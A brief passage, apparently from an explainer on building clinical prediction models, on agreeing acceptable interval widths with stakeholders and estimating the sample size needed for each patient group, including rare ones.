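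Developers can still set their own requirements. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* suggests discussing acceptable interval widths with patients, doctors and regulators before analysing the data. Developers could then estimate how many patients they need from each group, including groups that are rare in existing records.
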